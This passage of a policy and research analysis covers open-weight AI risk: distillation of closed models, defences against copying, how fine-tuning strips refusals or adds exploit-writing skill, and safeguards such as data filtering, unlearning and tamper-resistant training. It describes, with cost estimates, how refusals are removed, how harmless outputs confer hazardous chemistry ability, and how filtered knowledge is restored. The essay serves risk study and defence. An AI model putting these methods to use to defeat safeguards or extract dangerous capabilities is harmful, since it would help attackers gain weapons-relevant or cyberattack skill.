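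American security agencies take a stronger view. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six firms, this time including Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the agencies concluded from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. But the scale mainly shows that the firms think copying is worth the money, and is much weaker evidence of how far it improves their models.

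Wildeford and Bearman call for sanctions against the copiers in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, but describe the size of the transfer as "unclear and disputed". They explain that training on another model's answers can interact unpredictably with the rest of a developer's training, and doesn't always improve the result. Just Security also favours sanctions but says the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any one firm.

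Fudan University argues that copying can't replace a developer's own work on model design, such as DeepSeek's methods for processing long texts more cheaply. The university isn't neutral in this dispute either, but its point is sound, because a customer who reads Claude's answers learns nothing about how to build a model that runs cheaply.

If computing grows fourfold a year, as assumed earlier, a method that halves the computing a firm needs saves six months, and one that cuts it to a third saves about nine and a half. A firm that is now five months behind would be 11 to 14 months behind without copying. The growth rate is only illustrative. The real effect is probably smaller, because a firm that lost access to Claude could make some of its training data with its own models or other open ones.

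Distillation has most likely shortened open models' lag behind closed ones by some months, mainly in coding and tool use, the skills the firms asked Claude about most. It is unlikely to be the main reason strong open models exist, so stopping it would probably only delay them.

### Why Kimi K3 was weak at exploits

Closed developers might not need to prevent all copying of their models if their safeguards already keep copies from gaining the dangerous skills. At first glance, Kimi K3 seems to be an example. It did well on general tests but scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 76% for the leading American models.

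The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain this contrast. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, most of those answers probably covered general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so few answers of that kind would have reached Moonshot. But the British and American evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards and measured skills that ordinary customers hardly ever see.

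This would be good news for containment, because a developer could sell general skills while its filters kept the dangerous ones from both attackers and copiers. But K3's low score has other possible explanations, the simplest being that K3 learned little from Fable, in which case the filters made no difference.

Writing exploits may also be harder than most of what general tests measure, and the results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 support this. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored about 53% as high as GPT-5.5 on both ExploitBench and PortBench, the private coding test. A filter against cyberattacks shouldn't block ordinary coding, so it can't explain the PortBench gap. Compared with Mythos Preview, GLM-5.2 did worse on exploits (37% as high) than on PortBench (52%), so filtering may still have had some effect.

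Timing could explain much of the rest. GPT-5.5 came out about three months before K3 and scored 41% in CAISI's run of ExploitBench. K3 scored 32%, as one might expect from an open model a few months behind, just after the best closed models had improved sharply.

Finally, Moonshot may not have trained K3 for this work, whereas Z.ai did train GLM-5.3 for it. Anthropic's filters may have held K3 back, but another open model, GLM-5.3, could write complete exploits about two months after K3 appeared.

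A fairer test would compare K3 with closed models on coding tasks that are as hard as writing exploits but that no filter blocks. If K3 nearly matched the closed models on those tasks, the filtering hypothesis would look much stronger.

### Hazardous chemistry from harmless answers

The hypothesis also assumes that a student model learns a dangerous skill only from dangerous answers. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested this for chemistry in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*. They trained four open models on harmless answers from a closed one and measured the effect on eight hazardous tasks.

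They report the gain as the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (trained − weak) / (strong − weak).

Here "weak" is the open model's score before training, "trained" is its score afterwards, and "strong" is the closed model's score without its safeguards. Suppose the open model scores 2 and the closed model scores 4. If training raises the open model's score to 2.8, it has recovered 0.8 of the 2-point gap, or 40%.

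The real figure was 38.8% for Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, and 24.7% for the smallest model, which has 8 billion. Training on chemistry textbooks, or on the open models' own answers, had little effect or made the models worse. Training on answers about less closely related subjects helped much less. The open models had therefore learned something of substance, unlike the imitation models of 2023 that mostly picked up ChatGPT's style.

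Safeguards that blocked the harmful answers reduced Llama 3.3's gain by about a third. The model recovered 50.9% of the gap when the researchers trained it on harmful answers, and 33.7% when they trained it on a matching set of harmless ones.

A stronger teacher more than made up for that. Llama 3.3 trained on harmless answers from a newer model, Claude Opus 4, recovered 71.1% of the gap, still measured against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the invented scores, that would lift it to about 3.4. If the hazard threshold were 3, the open model would stay below it with the first teacher but exceed it with the second, even though its published weights were the same in both cases. Releasing a better closed model can therefore make an old open model more dangerous.

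The study has several weaknesses. It used only eight tasks, and its open models were already old when it came out. An AI model graded the written answers, and nobody tried to carry them out. The grader agreed with human experts on 88% of the answer pairs they compared, but it marked answers down for only about half of the mistakes that the researchers planted in good answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues point out that one small mistake can ruin a whole chemistry procedure, so the trained models may be less useful than their scores suggest. The measure is also relative, so recovering 40% of a gap doesn't show that a model has reached any particular level of danger.

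Still, the result makes it harder to believe that filters alone held K3 back. Moonshot allegedly collected coding answers from Claude, and because coding is closely related to exploit writing, training on them would probably teach some skill at exploits too. K3 may well have gained some, since it scored higher than GLM-5.2, but there is no version of K3 trained without Claude's answers to compare it with.

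### What the defences cost honest customers

Closed developers can make copying harder, but every method also affects people who aren't copying anything. Detection affects them least. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar requests spread over many accounts, because a single account may look ordinary. In the campaign it attributes to Alibaba, the accounts averaged about 27 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily match.

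Detecting copiers also produces false alarms. Suppose that 24,000 of a developer's million accounts are fraudulent, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 9,760 honest ones, so nearly a third of the flagged accounts would be honest. Companies that process documents in bulk would be at particular risk of being flagged, since their requests are repetitive, like those of copiers.

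Developers could detect more copying by sharing information, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to do so through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to Just Security, uncertainty about competition law limits what they share. Better sharing would do customers little harm, except that someone wrongly flagged by one company might lose access to several services at once.

Identity checks put more of the burden on honest people. Wildeford and Bearman propose light checks, mainly for customers who buy a lot of access. These would spare most casual users and make it harder for resellers to open thousands of accounts. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters used those routes most. Students, small firms and security researchers, whose work helps defenders, will therefore face more paperwork.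 Wildeford and Bearman also want stricter enforcement of geographic limits, which could catch honest customers who use a VPN for their own security.

A developer can also hide its model's reasoning, or show only a summary, so that copiers get the answer without the steps. This makes it harder for customers to check an answer or see where the model went wrong, and it only partly protects against copying. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning. Reasoning written afterwards may not match how the model reached the answer, but a student model may still learn from it. Copiers can also use the model as a grader without seeing its reasoning.

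Stricter filters can make a model much less useful to honest users and still give essentially no protection against this kind of copying. Kaunismaa and colleagues tried a demonstration version of Claude whose classifiers had withstood thousands of hours of attempts to get past them. It refused 99.92% of their harmless chemistry questions, including one about the easiest and safest chemical to make, so a chemistry student would have found it almost useless. Even so, the researchers collected enough permitted answers to train Llama 3.3 to recover 49.0% of the gap, about the same as with an unguarded model (47.2%).

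Restricting access works best. While Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, it could check each one and had far fewer accounts to watch. But everyone else has to do without the model, including hospitals and small software projects that could have used it to find flaws in their own software. The developer also loses sales while the restriction lasts, and if a competitor sells a similar model, copiers can train on that model's outputs instead.

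In April a House committee advanced a bill that would require officials to identify developers that copy closed models and would let the president sanction them. American cloud companies would have to screen their customers more closely, and firms that had built products on those developers' open models could face legal trouble.

All these measures protect only the closed model. Once a developer has trained an open model on Claude's answers, other developers can train their own models on its answers. Just Security cites an analysis of Chinese developers that found skills spreading this way, from the few firms that copied American models to others that built on their releases. Someone who copies from an open model on their own computers doesn't need an Anthropic account, so Anthropic can't detect the copying or ban them.

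## What further training adds to a released model

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and the result may be more dangerous than the model its developer tested. Further training can stop the model from refusing harmful requests, bring out an ability it already had but rarely showed (called elicitation), or give it a new ability. People often confuse these effects because all three raise the score on a test of dangerous skills. But removing refusals takes little training and can't give the model new abilities, while adding them usually takes far more training and has no obvious limit.

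### Telling the effects apart

Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and 50% after further training. To find out why, an evaluator can start by counting refusals. If the original model refused most of the tasks, but did as well as the trained model on harmless tasks that need the same skills, the training only removed refusals.

If the original model seldom refused, the evaluator can let it try each task many times. A model with a chance *p* of solving a task on one try will solve it at least once in *k* independent tries with probability

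1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model with a 2% chance of solving a task on each try has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries, so a task that the model fails once may still be within its ability. If further training mostly helps with tasks that the original model could solve within 100 tries, the training has made an existing ability more reliable. If the trained model solves many tasks that the original fails in hundreds of tries, even when the original has plenty of time and good tools, the ability is probably new. Nobody can be certain that it is new, because someone may still find a better way to use the original model.

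The way an evaluator runs a test can also hide an ability. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute gave GLM-5.3 the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. The model averaged only 0.61 points out of 16, less than the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. According to the records, GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the tasks. The institute changed how the test software handled the models' reasoning and ran both again. This time GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. Neither model had been trained between the runs, so the first run had greatly understated what GLM-5.3 could already do.

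### The ability behind refusals

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much dangerous ability refusals were hiding in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, two families of open models from 2024. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability" as

accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of harmless multiple-choice questions on related science or security that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that it answers. A model with 80% accuracy that complies with 5% of harmful requests scores 0.04 (0.80 × 0.05). If compliance rises to 90% and accuracy stays the same, the score rises to 0.72. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, here 0.68.

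The table shows Llama 3's results in biology before and after its refusals were removed with the same method at every model size.

| Parameters | Accuracy before and after | Compliance before and after | Effective capability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57%, 57% | 2%, 58% | 0.01, 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 66%, 67% | 3%, 70% | 0.02, 0.47 |
| 8 billion | 73%, 73% | 0%, 73% | 0.00, 0.53 |
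| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82%, 82% | 18%, 78% | 0.15, 0.64 |
| 405 billion | 85%, 85% | 3%, 80% | 0.03, 0.68 |

Accuracy hardly changed, as one would expect if the training only removed refusals. The safety gap grew from 0.32 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, but it didn't grow steadily with size because the model with 70 billion parameters had refused less to begin with. The largest model complied with about 5% of harmful chemistry and cyberattack requests before the training and 86 or 87% after it.

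Part of this growth occurred because the method worked more completely on larger models. Another method raised compliance to 98% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 99% in the 70-billion-parameter one, and the models scored 0.73 and 0.81 respectively. Both models refused almost nothing, so the remaining difference in scores comes from the larger model's greater knowledge.

In Qwen2.5, the gap grew mainly because the larger models instead had better refusal training, which made the released versions look safer without reducing what they knew. The 1.5-billion-parameter version already complied with 75% of the harmful biology requests before further training, so its refusals hid very little and the gap was only 0.03. The 72-billion-parameter version complied with 21% before further training and 92% after, for a gap of 0.60.

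People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. After fine-tuning on harmless answers alone, the 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with 86% of the harmful biology requests, up from 0%. A company that adapts an open model for customer service and publishes the result may therefore unintentionally release a model that is more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The measure is crude, since a model that always complied but guessed at random among four answers would score 0.25. Nobody checked whether the models' answers to the harmful requests were correct, and Dombrowski and colleagues note that the score may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. The models are also old, but developers still rely on refusal training, so tests that leave refusals in place will probably understate what a determined user can get from an open model.

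### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI staff trained a version of it for harmful uses, with the company's best reinforcement-learning methods. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't train such a model from scratch.

Removing refusals was easy. The model then refused almost no harmful requests, and it scored no lower on general tests such as science questions.

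For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to answer expert questions while searching the web. They compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 without refusals and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The trained model beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how but did worse than o3 on the other three in-house tests. On four further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model with web search.

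Some of the largest gains came from removing refusals. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, while the trained version beat the experts' score of about 20%. The released model seldom refused questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols, and on these the trained version still scored below the experts' 54%, although the researchers had made extra training data for that skill. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web search, so little of it seems to have come from new biological ability in the weights.

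The researchers also considered whether an attacker could restore the biology text that OpenAI had cut from the training data. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained on roughly twice as much biology text. The researchers took this as a sign that adding the text back wouldn't bring quick gains, but they didn't test this.

To test how much training could improve gpt-oss at cyberattacks, OpenAI trained it on 264 security puzzles from student and other competitions, then tested it on professional puzzles it hadn't seen and on five simulated networks. Its puzzle scores rose by less than the margin of error. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0% on the networks. Removing refusals made no difference because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Web search found something useful only 4% of the time.

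Other ways of drawing out the model's skill added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker looking for flaws in a copy of the software could make that many tries, but someone attacking a live network would probably get caught.

Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising ideas too soon.

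The trained gpt-oss stayed below o3 overall, but the researchers warned that if AI kept improving at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level of OpenAI's framework.

### Whether OpenAI's effort sets a limit

OpenAI's staff know more about reinforcement learning than almost any attacker, so their result is good evidence of what a less skilled team could have done with gpt-oss at the time. But the company had a commercial reason to want a reassuring answer.

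This limit isn't permanent. The researchers' training dataset was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, although other studies had got better results with more elaborate ones. An attacker today could also use newer training methods and have stronger models write the training examples. The weights of gpt-oss haven't changed since August 2025, but the maximum capability someone can get from them may have increased.

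The result is also weak evidence about other models. OpenAI expected only modest gains from further training because it had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. A model that had received less of this training might gain much more.

### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

In June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was then probably the most capable open model, according to CAISI. Two months later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the new model, attributes every gain to post-training, because both models have the same pretrained base. Comparing the two models therefore helps isolate the effect of further post-training.

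| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (per cent) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (per cent) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, two hours per task (solved out of 869) | 29 | 105 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six hours per task (solved out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 293 |

In each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, a model has to make a program fail by triggering a known bug. *GLM-5.3* (2026), by the technology company noze, points out that this isn't the same as discovering a new flaw. ExploitGym, like ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. ExploitGym covers ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the core of the Linux operating system.

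GLM-5.3 gained most on the harder part of the work. It recovered 58% of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, and 36% on ExploitGym with six hours, by the measure Kaunismaa and colleagues used for chemistry. On CyberGym it passed GPT-5.6 Sol, though GLM-5.2 had been only six points behind.

The number of steps in an exploit may explain why the gains were so uneven, because small improvements in reliability can have a large effect on long tasks. If an attack takes ten steps and a model completes each one 87% of the time, it will finish the whole attack 25% of the time. If training raises its success rate on each step to 94%, it will finish 54% of the time, though a test of any single step would show a gain of only seven percentage points. ExploitBench gives credit for partial success, so its scores don't follow this calculation exactly.

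Japan's institute found much the same improvement as Z.ai did. GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 points, or 52% of the maximum, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. It reached the most serious level of attack on 8 of the 41 flaws, while GLM-5.2 didn't reach that level on any. ExploitBench uses public flaws, so some of them may have been in GLM-5.3's training data. Prior exposure can't explain the model's later success against Firefox, because there it worked from fixes that Mozilla published after the model was released.

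### Hidden ability or new ability

GLM-5.2 had refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals, so removing refusals alone does not explain the higher scores. It is less clear whether the training brought out an ability that GLM-5.2 already had.

The ExploitGym results suggest that at least some of GLM-5.3's capability was new. It solved 105 tasks with two hours for each, while GLM-5.2 solved only 39 even with six hours for each.

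But these scores come from one to three attempts at each task, and a longer attempt isn't equivalent to hundreds of attempts. Even GLM-5.2's zero out of 41 in the Japanese test isn't conclusive. If it had a 5% chance of reaching the most serious level on each flaw, it would still miss all 41 about one time in eight. Running GLM-5.2 several hundred times on the tasks that only GLM-5.3 solved could show whether it can solve them too.

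Z.ai calls the cyber skills "emergent" and says they developed faster than it expected. KrASIA, a business news site, similarly reports that GLM-5.3 wasn't trained as a dedicated cybersecurity model. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai deliberately added tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, though it hadn't planned for the model to improve so much at exploiting them. "Emergent" therefore fairly describes some of the exploit writing, but not the cyber skills as a whole.

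The rest of the training consisted of long software jobs. In one, the model had to find out why a training system was running slowly, fix it, and prove that the fix hadn't made the results worse. Work like this teaches a model to manage its time, use tools and persist, which is where gpt-oss had failed. That may be why GLM-5.3 improved so much while gpt-oss, trained on short puzzles, hardly improved. But the two cases also differ in model size and are separated by a year of progress in training methods, so this explanation is only plausible.

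### The ceiling of released weights

A test before release measures what a model can do with the training it has had so far, which is a lower limit on what its weights could do later. If the hazard threshold had been 40% on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 would have been well below it in June 2026, and a model built on the same base would have been well above it in August.

GLM-5.3 isn't the upper limit either, since *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its skill at finding flaws kept rising as Z.ai increased the training. Post-training also improved open models' exploit writing more than the new model Kimi K3 had. Kimi K3, which has nearly four times as many parameters as GLM-5.3, had scored 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests that summer.

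Developers can therefore close part of the gap without another large pretraining run, which matters when computing power is scarce. For the same reason, evaluators would have to reassess the danger of an open model as training methods improve.

Further training can probably add less in biology. In CAISI's tests, Z.ai's training raised the score on science questions only from 91.4% for GLM-5.2 to 91.7% for GLM-5.3. Both scores are close to the maximum, so this is weak evidence by itself. But it fits the results for Olmo 3 and for OpenAI's biology training, where further training also seems to have added little knowledge.

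### A laboratory's budget and an outsider's

Z.ai had resources that few outsiders have. Its technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes software that lets a model keep attempting tasks while other computers use finished attempts to train it, so that chips don't sit idle. The company also built a large collection of practice tasks, and it hasn't disclosed the training data for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's success shows what is possible with the base model, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do in a rented data centre.

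The model's size is also an obstacle. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) says that running it takes at least 217 GB of memory, and calls the hardware requirement brutal. noze mentions software that can run GLM-5.2 with about 25 GB of memory by reading most of the weights from disk as needed, but this is slow.

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. Ordinary training needs roughly 16 bytes per weight, or about 12,000 GB for a 753-billion-weight model. That would fill the memory of about 150 chips with 80 GB each. Methods that adjust only a small set of added weights need much less memory.

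### What further training costs

Almost anyone with some technical skill can remove a model's refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues did this to the 405-billion-parameter Llama on a single machine with eight data-centre chips. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, such a machine costs $576 a day. Most attackers don't need to spend that, because others have already published altered versions of many models.

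Adding skill costs more. Neither Z.ai nor OpenAI has published the cost, so the figures here are a rough estimate. At the same assumed price, 150 chips cost about $330,000 a month. The model also has to attempt many tasks, and running GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench cost the Japanese institute an estimated $16.57 per task. At that rate, 100 attempts at each of 264 tasks of similar difficulty, the number of puzzles OpenAI had, would cost about $440,000. Together, a month of chips and the attempts would cost about $770,000, a little below the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

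This sum probably understates the cost for a beginner because it leaves out salaries and failed experiments. But an attacker who adjusts only some of the weights, or starts from a smaller model, could spend far less.

AI is making the labour cheaper. Z.ai needed more practice tasks than its staff could write, so it had AI agents build them and sometimes design the scoring too. Another agent checked that each task was possible and graded the results. Z.ai counted a grader's verdict only if that grader had accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. An outsider could now use GLM-5.3 itself for much of this work. The model would help less in biology, where a computer can't check the results.

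PostTrainBench tests whether an AI agent can do the training by itself. The agent has to improve a model that has only been pretrained. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 and GLM-5.2 scored 31.7, while the best model in the comparison, open or closed, scored 41.8. An open model can therefore do this work nearly as well as the best closed ones Z.ai tested. Z.ai ran the tests itself and replaced the benchmark's check for cheating with its own, so the exact scores deserve some caution. A good score also doesn't show that an agent could retrain a model as large as GLM-5.3 without expert help.

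If the cost of post-training halved every six months, as the cost of image recognition once did, a project that costs $770,000 now would cost about $48,000 in two years. Image recognition is a different kind of AI, so post-training costs may not fall at the same rate. But each new open model also gives outsiders a more capable starting point for free.

So far, few outsiders seem to have retrained GLM-5.3. Its Hugging Face page listed three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones, in a month when people downloaded the model about 410,000 times. Most people who changed it wanted to run it on cheaper hardware. The count leaves out versions that people keep private, as a criminal group or a government probably would. Once one person publishes a more dangerous version, other attackers can download it without paying for the training.

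## Keeping dangerous skills out of the open model before release

Anyone can train an open model further, so a safeguard inside its weights is useful only if it survives that training. Refusals don't survive it, because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. It may be better for a developer to keep that knowledge out from the start, or to damage it so badly that an attacker would have to teach it to the model again. If the damage affected only dangerous subjects, the developer could release a model that matched its strongest one at everything else.

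Researchers want a model to fail in certain subjects, which they call the forget domain, and to still do well in everything else, which they call the retain domain. A good safeguard lowers scores only in the forget domain and is hard to undo.

### Filtering the training text

A developer can remove hazardous text before pretraining, so that the model never learns from it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed biology documents that might be relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a technical word list, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the last part of training, a gentler version used a small classifier to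 keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged. Filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

The researchers then tested the models on harmless questions about related biology. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. On common sense, reading and subjects outside biology, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

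To test how durable the filtering was, the researchers trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training (each step adjusts the weights once), more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid those other safeguards but didn't bring back the filtered knowledge.

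These models were weak, even for their size, and the researchers hadn't trained them to hold a conversation. A more capable model might work out more from the text that remains. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives some reason to think that filtering holds up as models grow, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and compared removing individual words and phrases with removing whole documents. When they removed words and phrases, their largest model understood medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents was much less effective, and the resulting model matched an ordinary one trained with about 1/30 of the computing.

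Both kinds of filtering were also harder to undo than a leading safeguard added after pretraining. In the largest models, undoing word-by-word removal took 13 times as much text as undoing that safeguard, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues had found a tenfold advantage for document filtering. Filtering probably lasts longer than safeguards added later, but the two studies used different subjects, models and rival safeguards, so the size of the advantage is still unknown.

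How well a filter works depends on its details. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss seems to have achieved little. They add that developers rarely disclose how much text they removed, which makes it hard to tell why some filters work and others fail. The term "safety filtering" can also mislead. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it means removing sexual content and personal data from a language model's training text. The report leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

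### Putting the knowledge back

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and showed the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well, using the summaries for facts they lacked. A model with web search can find many facts itself.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document hardly needs a model to read it. That is fair for a single fact. But human experts search their own fields better than beginners do, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models, though they know of no test of this in large ones. If they are right, a filtered model would also be worse at finding what it needs. The biology scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss rose partly because of web search, which suggests that search does weaken filtering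 as a defence.

An attacker who has suitable text can also train the knowledge back in, and the computing is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one training run like those used to attack the models in *Deep Ignorance* takes about 10 hours on one data-centre chip, or $50 at $5 an hour. This assumes that 10,000 training steps are enough to restore what the filter removed. The computing needed grows in proportion to a model's size, so the same run on a model 100 times as large would cost about $5,000, and perhaps more if larger models also need more text.

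Getting good text may be a bigger obstacle to an attacker than computing. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that text for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Computing would then be less than 1% of the total cost for a model the size of theirs. The collection of harmless text and test questions they drew on had cost its creators more than $200,000.

This obstacle hardly exists where the removed data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues studied models trained on protein sequences instead of human language. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. The researchers trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36%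 as much in viral ones. But further training on viral proteins, most of which are in public databases, restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model.

The text an attacker needs to train a language model may also be easier to get than O'Brien and colleagues suppose. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiment, open models gained hazardous ability from a closed model's harmless answers. Those open models' training data had not been strictly filtered, so the result may not carry over to models whose data had been. But an attacker might get much of the missing material from a closed model without asking for anything dangerous.

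### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Filtering has to come before pretraining, which is no help to a developer with a finished model. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge afterwards. In its simplest form, the developer trains the model on both ordinary and hazardous text to reduce

loss on ordinary text − *λ* × loss on hazardous text.

Because of the minus sign, the training makes the model worse at predicting hazardous text. A larger *λ* removes more of this ability but risks more damage to the model's other abilities. Other methods scramble the model's internal response to hazardous text while preserving its response to ordinary text. O'Brien and colleagues found that one of these, circuit breaking, stopped a model from using hazardous information in a document supplied with the question, which addressed the main weakness of filtering. But none of their models, including those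 with both filtering and circuit breaking, withstood an attacker who combined supplied documents with further training.

Unlearning usually fails because it leaves most of the knowledge in place and only blocks the model from using it. A little training on almost anything can remove the block. Tamper-resistant training is an attempt to fix this. The developer makes a copy of the model, attacks it with further training, and measures how much of the dangerous skill returns. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same attack would recover less, and repeats the process many times.

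In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported that their safeguards for restricting weapons knowledge and for refusing harmful requests were the first to withstand rigorous attacks. Later that year, Qi and colleagues tested such safeguards again and found them less durable than their developers had reported. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use the method because Qi's group and another had found that it held up poorly against further training and made models less fluent and less capable in other subjects.

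Results since then have mostly been discouraging. Developers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of examples of hostile training, but Casper and colleagues know of none that lasted more than several hundred steps when other people attacked it. One reason is that developers train against a narrow range of attacks, and attackers can use others. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that well-known attacks that earlier tests had left out raised success rates against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

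Better testing would at least expose weak safeguards before release. Earlier studies used such different attacks and measures that their results were hard to compare, so *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open models against nine kinds of attack under the same rules. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai helped to write, also rates unlearning as weak and calls filtering training data one of the most durable defences available. Z.ai hasn't said whether it did this for GLM-5.3.

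### Skills in removable modules

A developer who relies on filtering has to pretrain one model for the public and another for trusted customers. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) get both models from one training run. They add a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology modules always learn from it, but the rest of the model learns from it only part of the time. Deleting the virology modules afterwards leaves a model close to one that never saw most of that text.

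Researchers tested removable modules for knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Removing a module worked as well as filtering the sensitive text out of the training data, and far better when much of that text was unlabeled. The models had up to 5 billion parameters, and the effect on the removed subjects grew with model size. A developer could keep the complete model on its own servers and publish a copy without the sensitive modules, which would be the closest anyone has come to removing a capability from a model the way developers remove a feature from ordinary software.

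Roland and colleagues tested against a weak attacker, though, with about half a million tokens of text, 1/600 of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect an attacker with a larger budget to recover part of what was removed. They also trained their cybersecurity module on research papers, so taking it out removes knowledge of the literature, which is quite different from the practical skill of breaking into a program.

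### Why biology separates more easily than cyber skill

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Much hazardous biology consists of such precise facts, since a model can't easily work out the properties of a particular virus from history books and computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

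Writing exploits depends on the same abilities as ordinary debugging, so developers can't remove the skill by cutting a small set of documents from the training data. A model can also practise on real programs while a computer checks whether each attack worked, so an attacker doesn't need to collect secret text. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question.

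GLM-5.3 gives some evidence on how closely cyber skill is tied to coding skill. Z.ai wrote on the model's page that its cyber skill grew faster than the company expected, but Axios reported that Z.ai had also trained it to find vulnerabilities. If the skill came entirely from better coding, no developer could publish a strong coding model without it.

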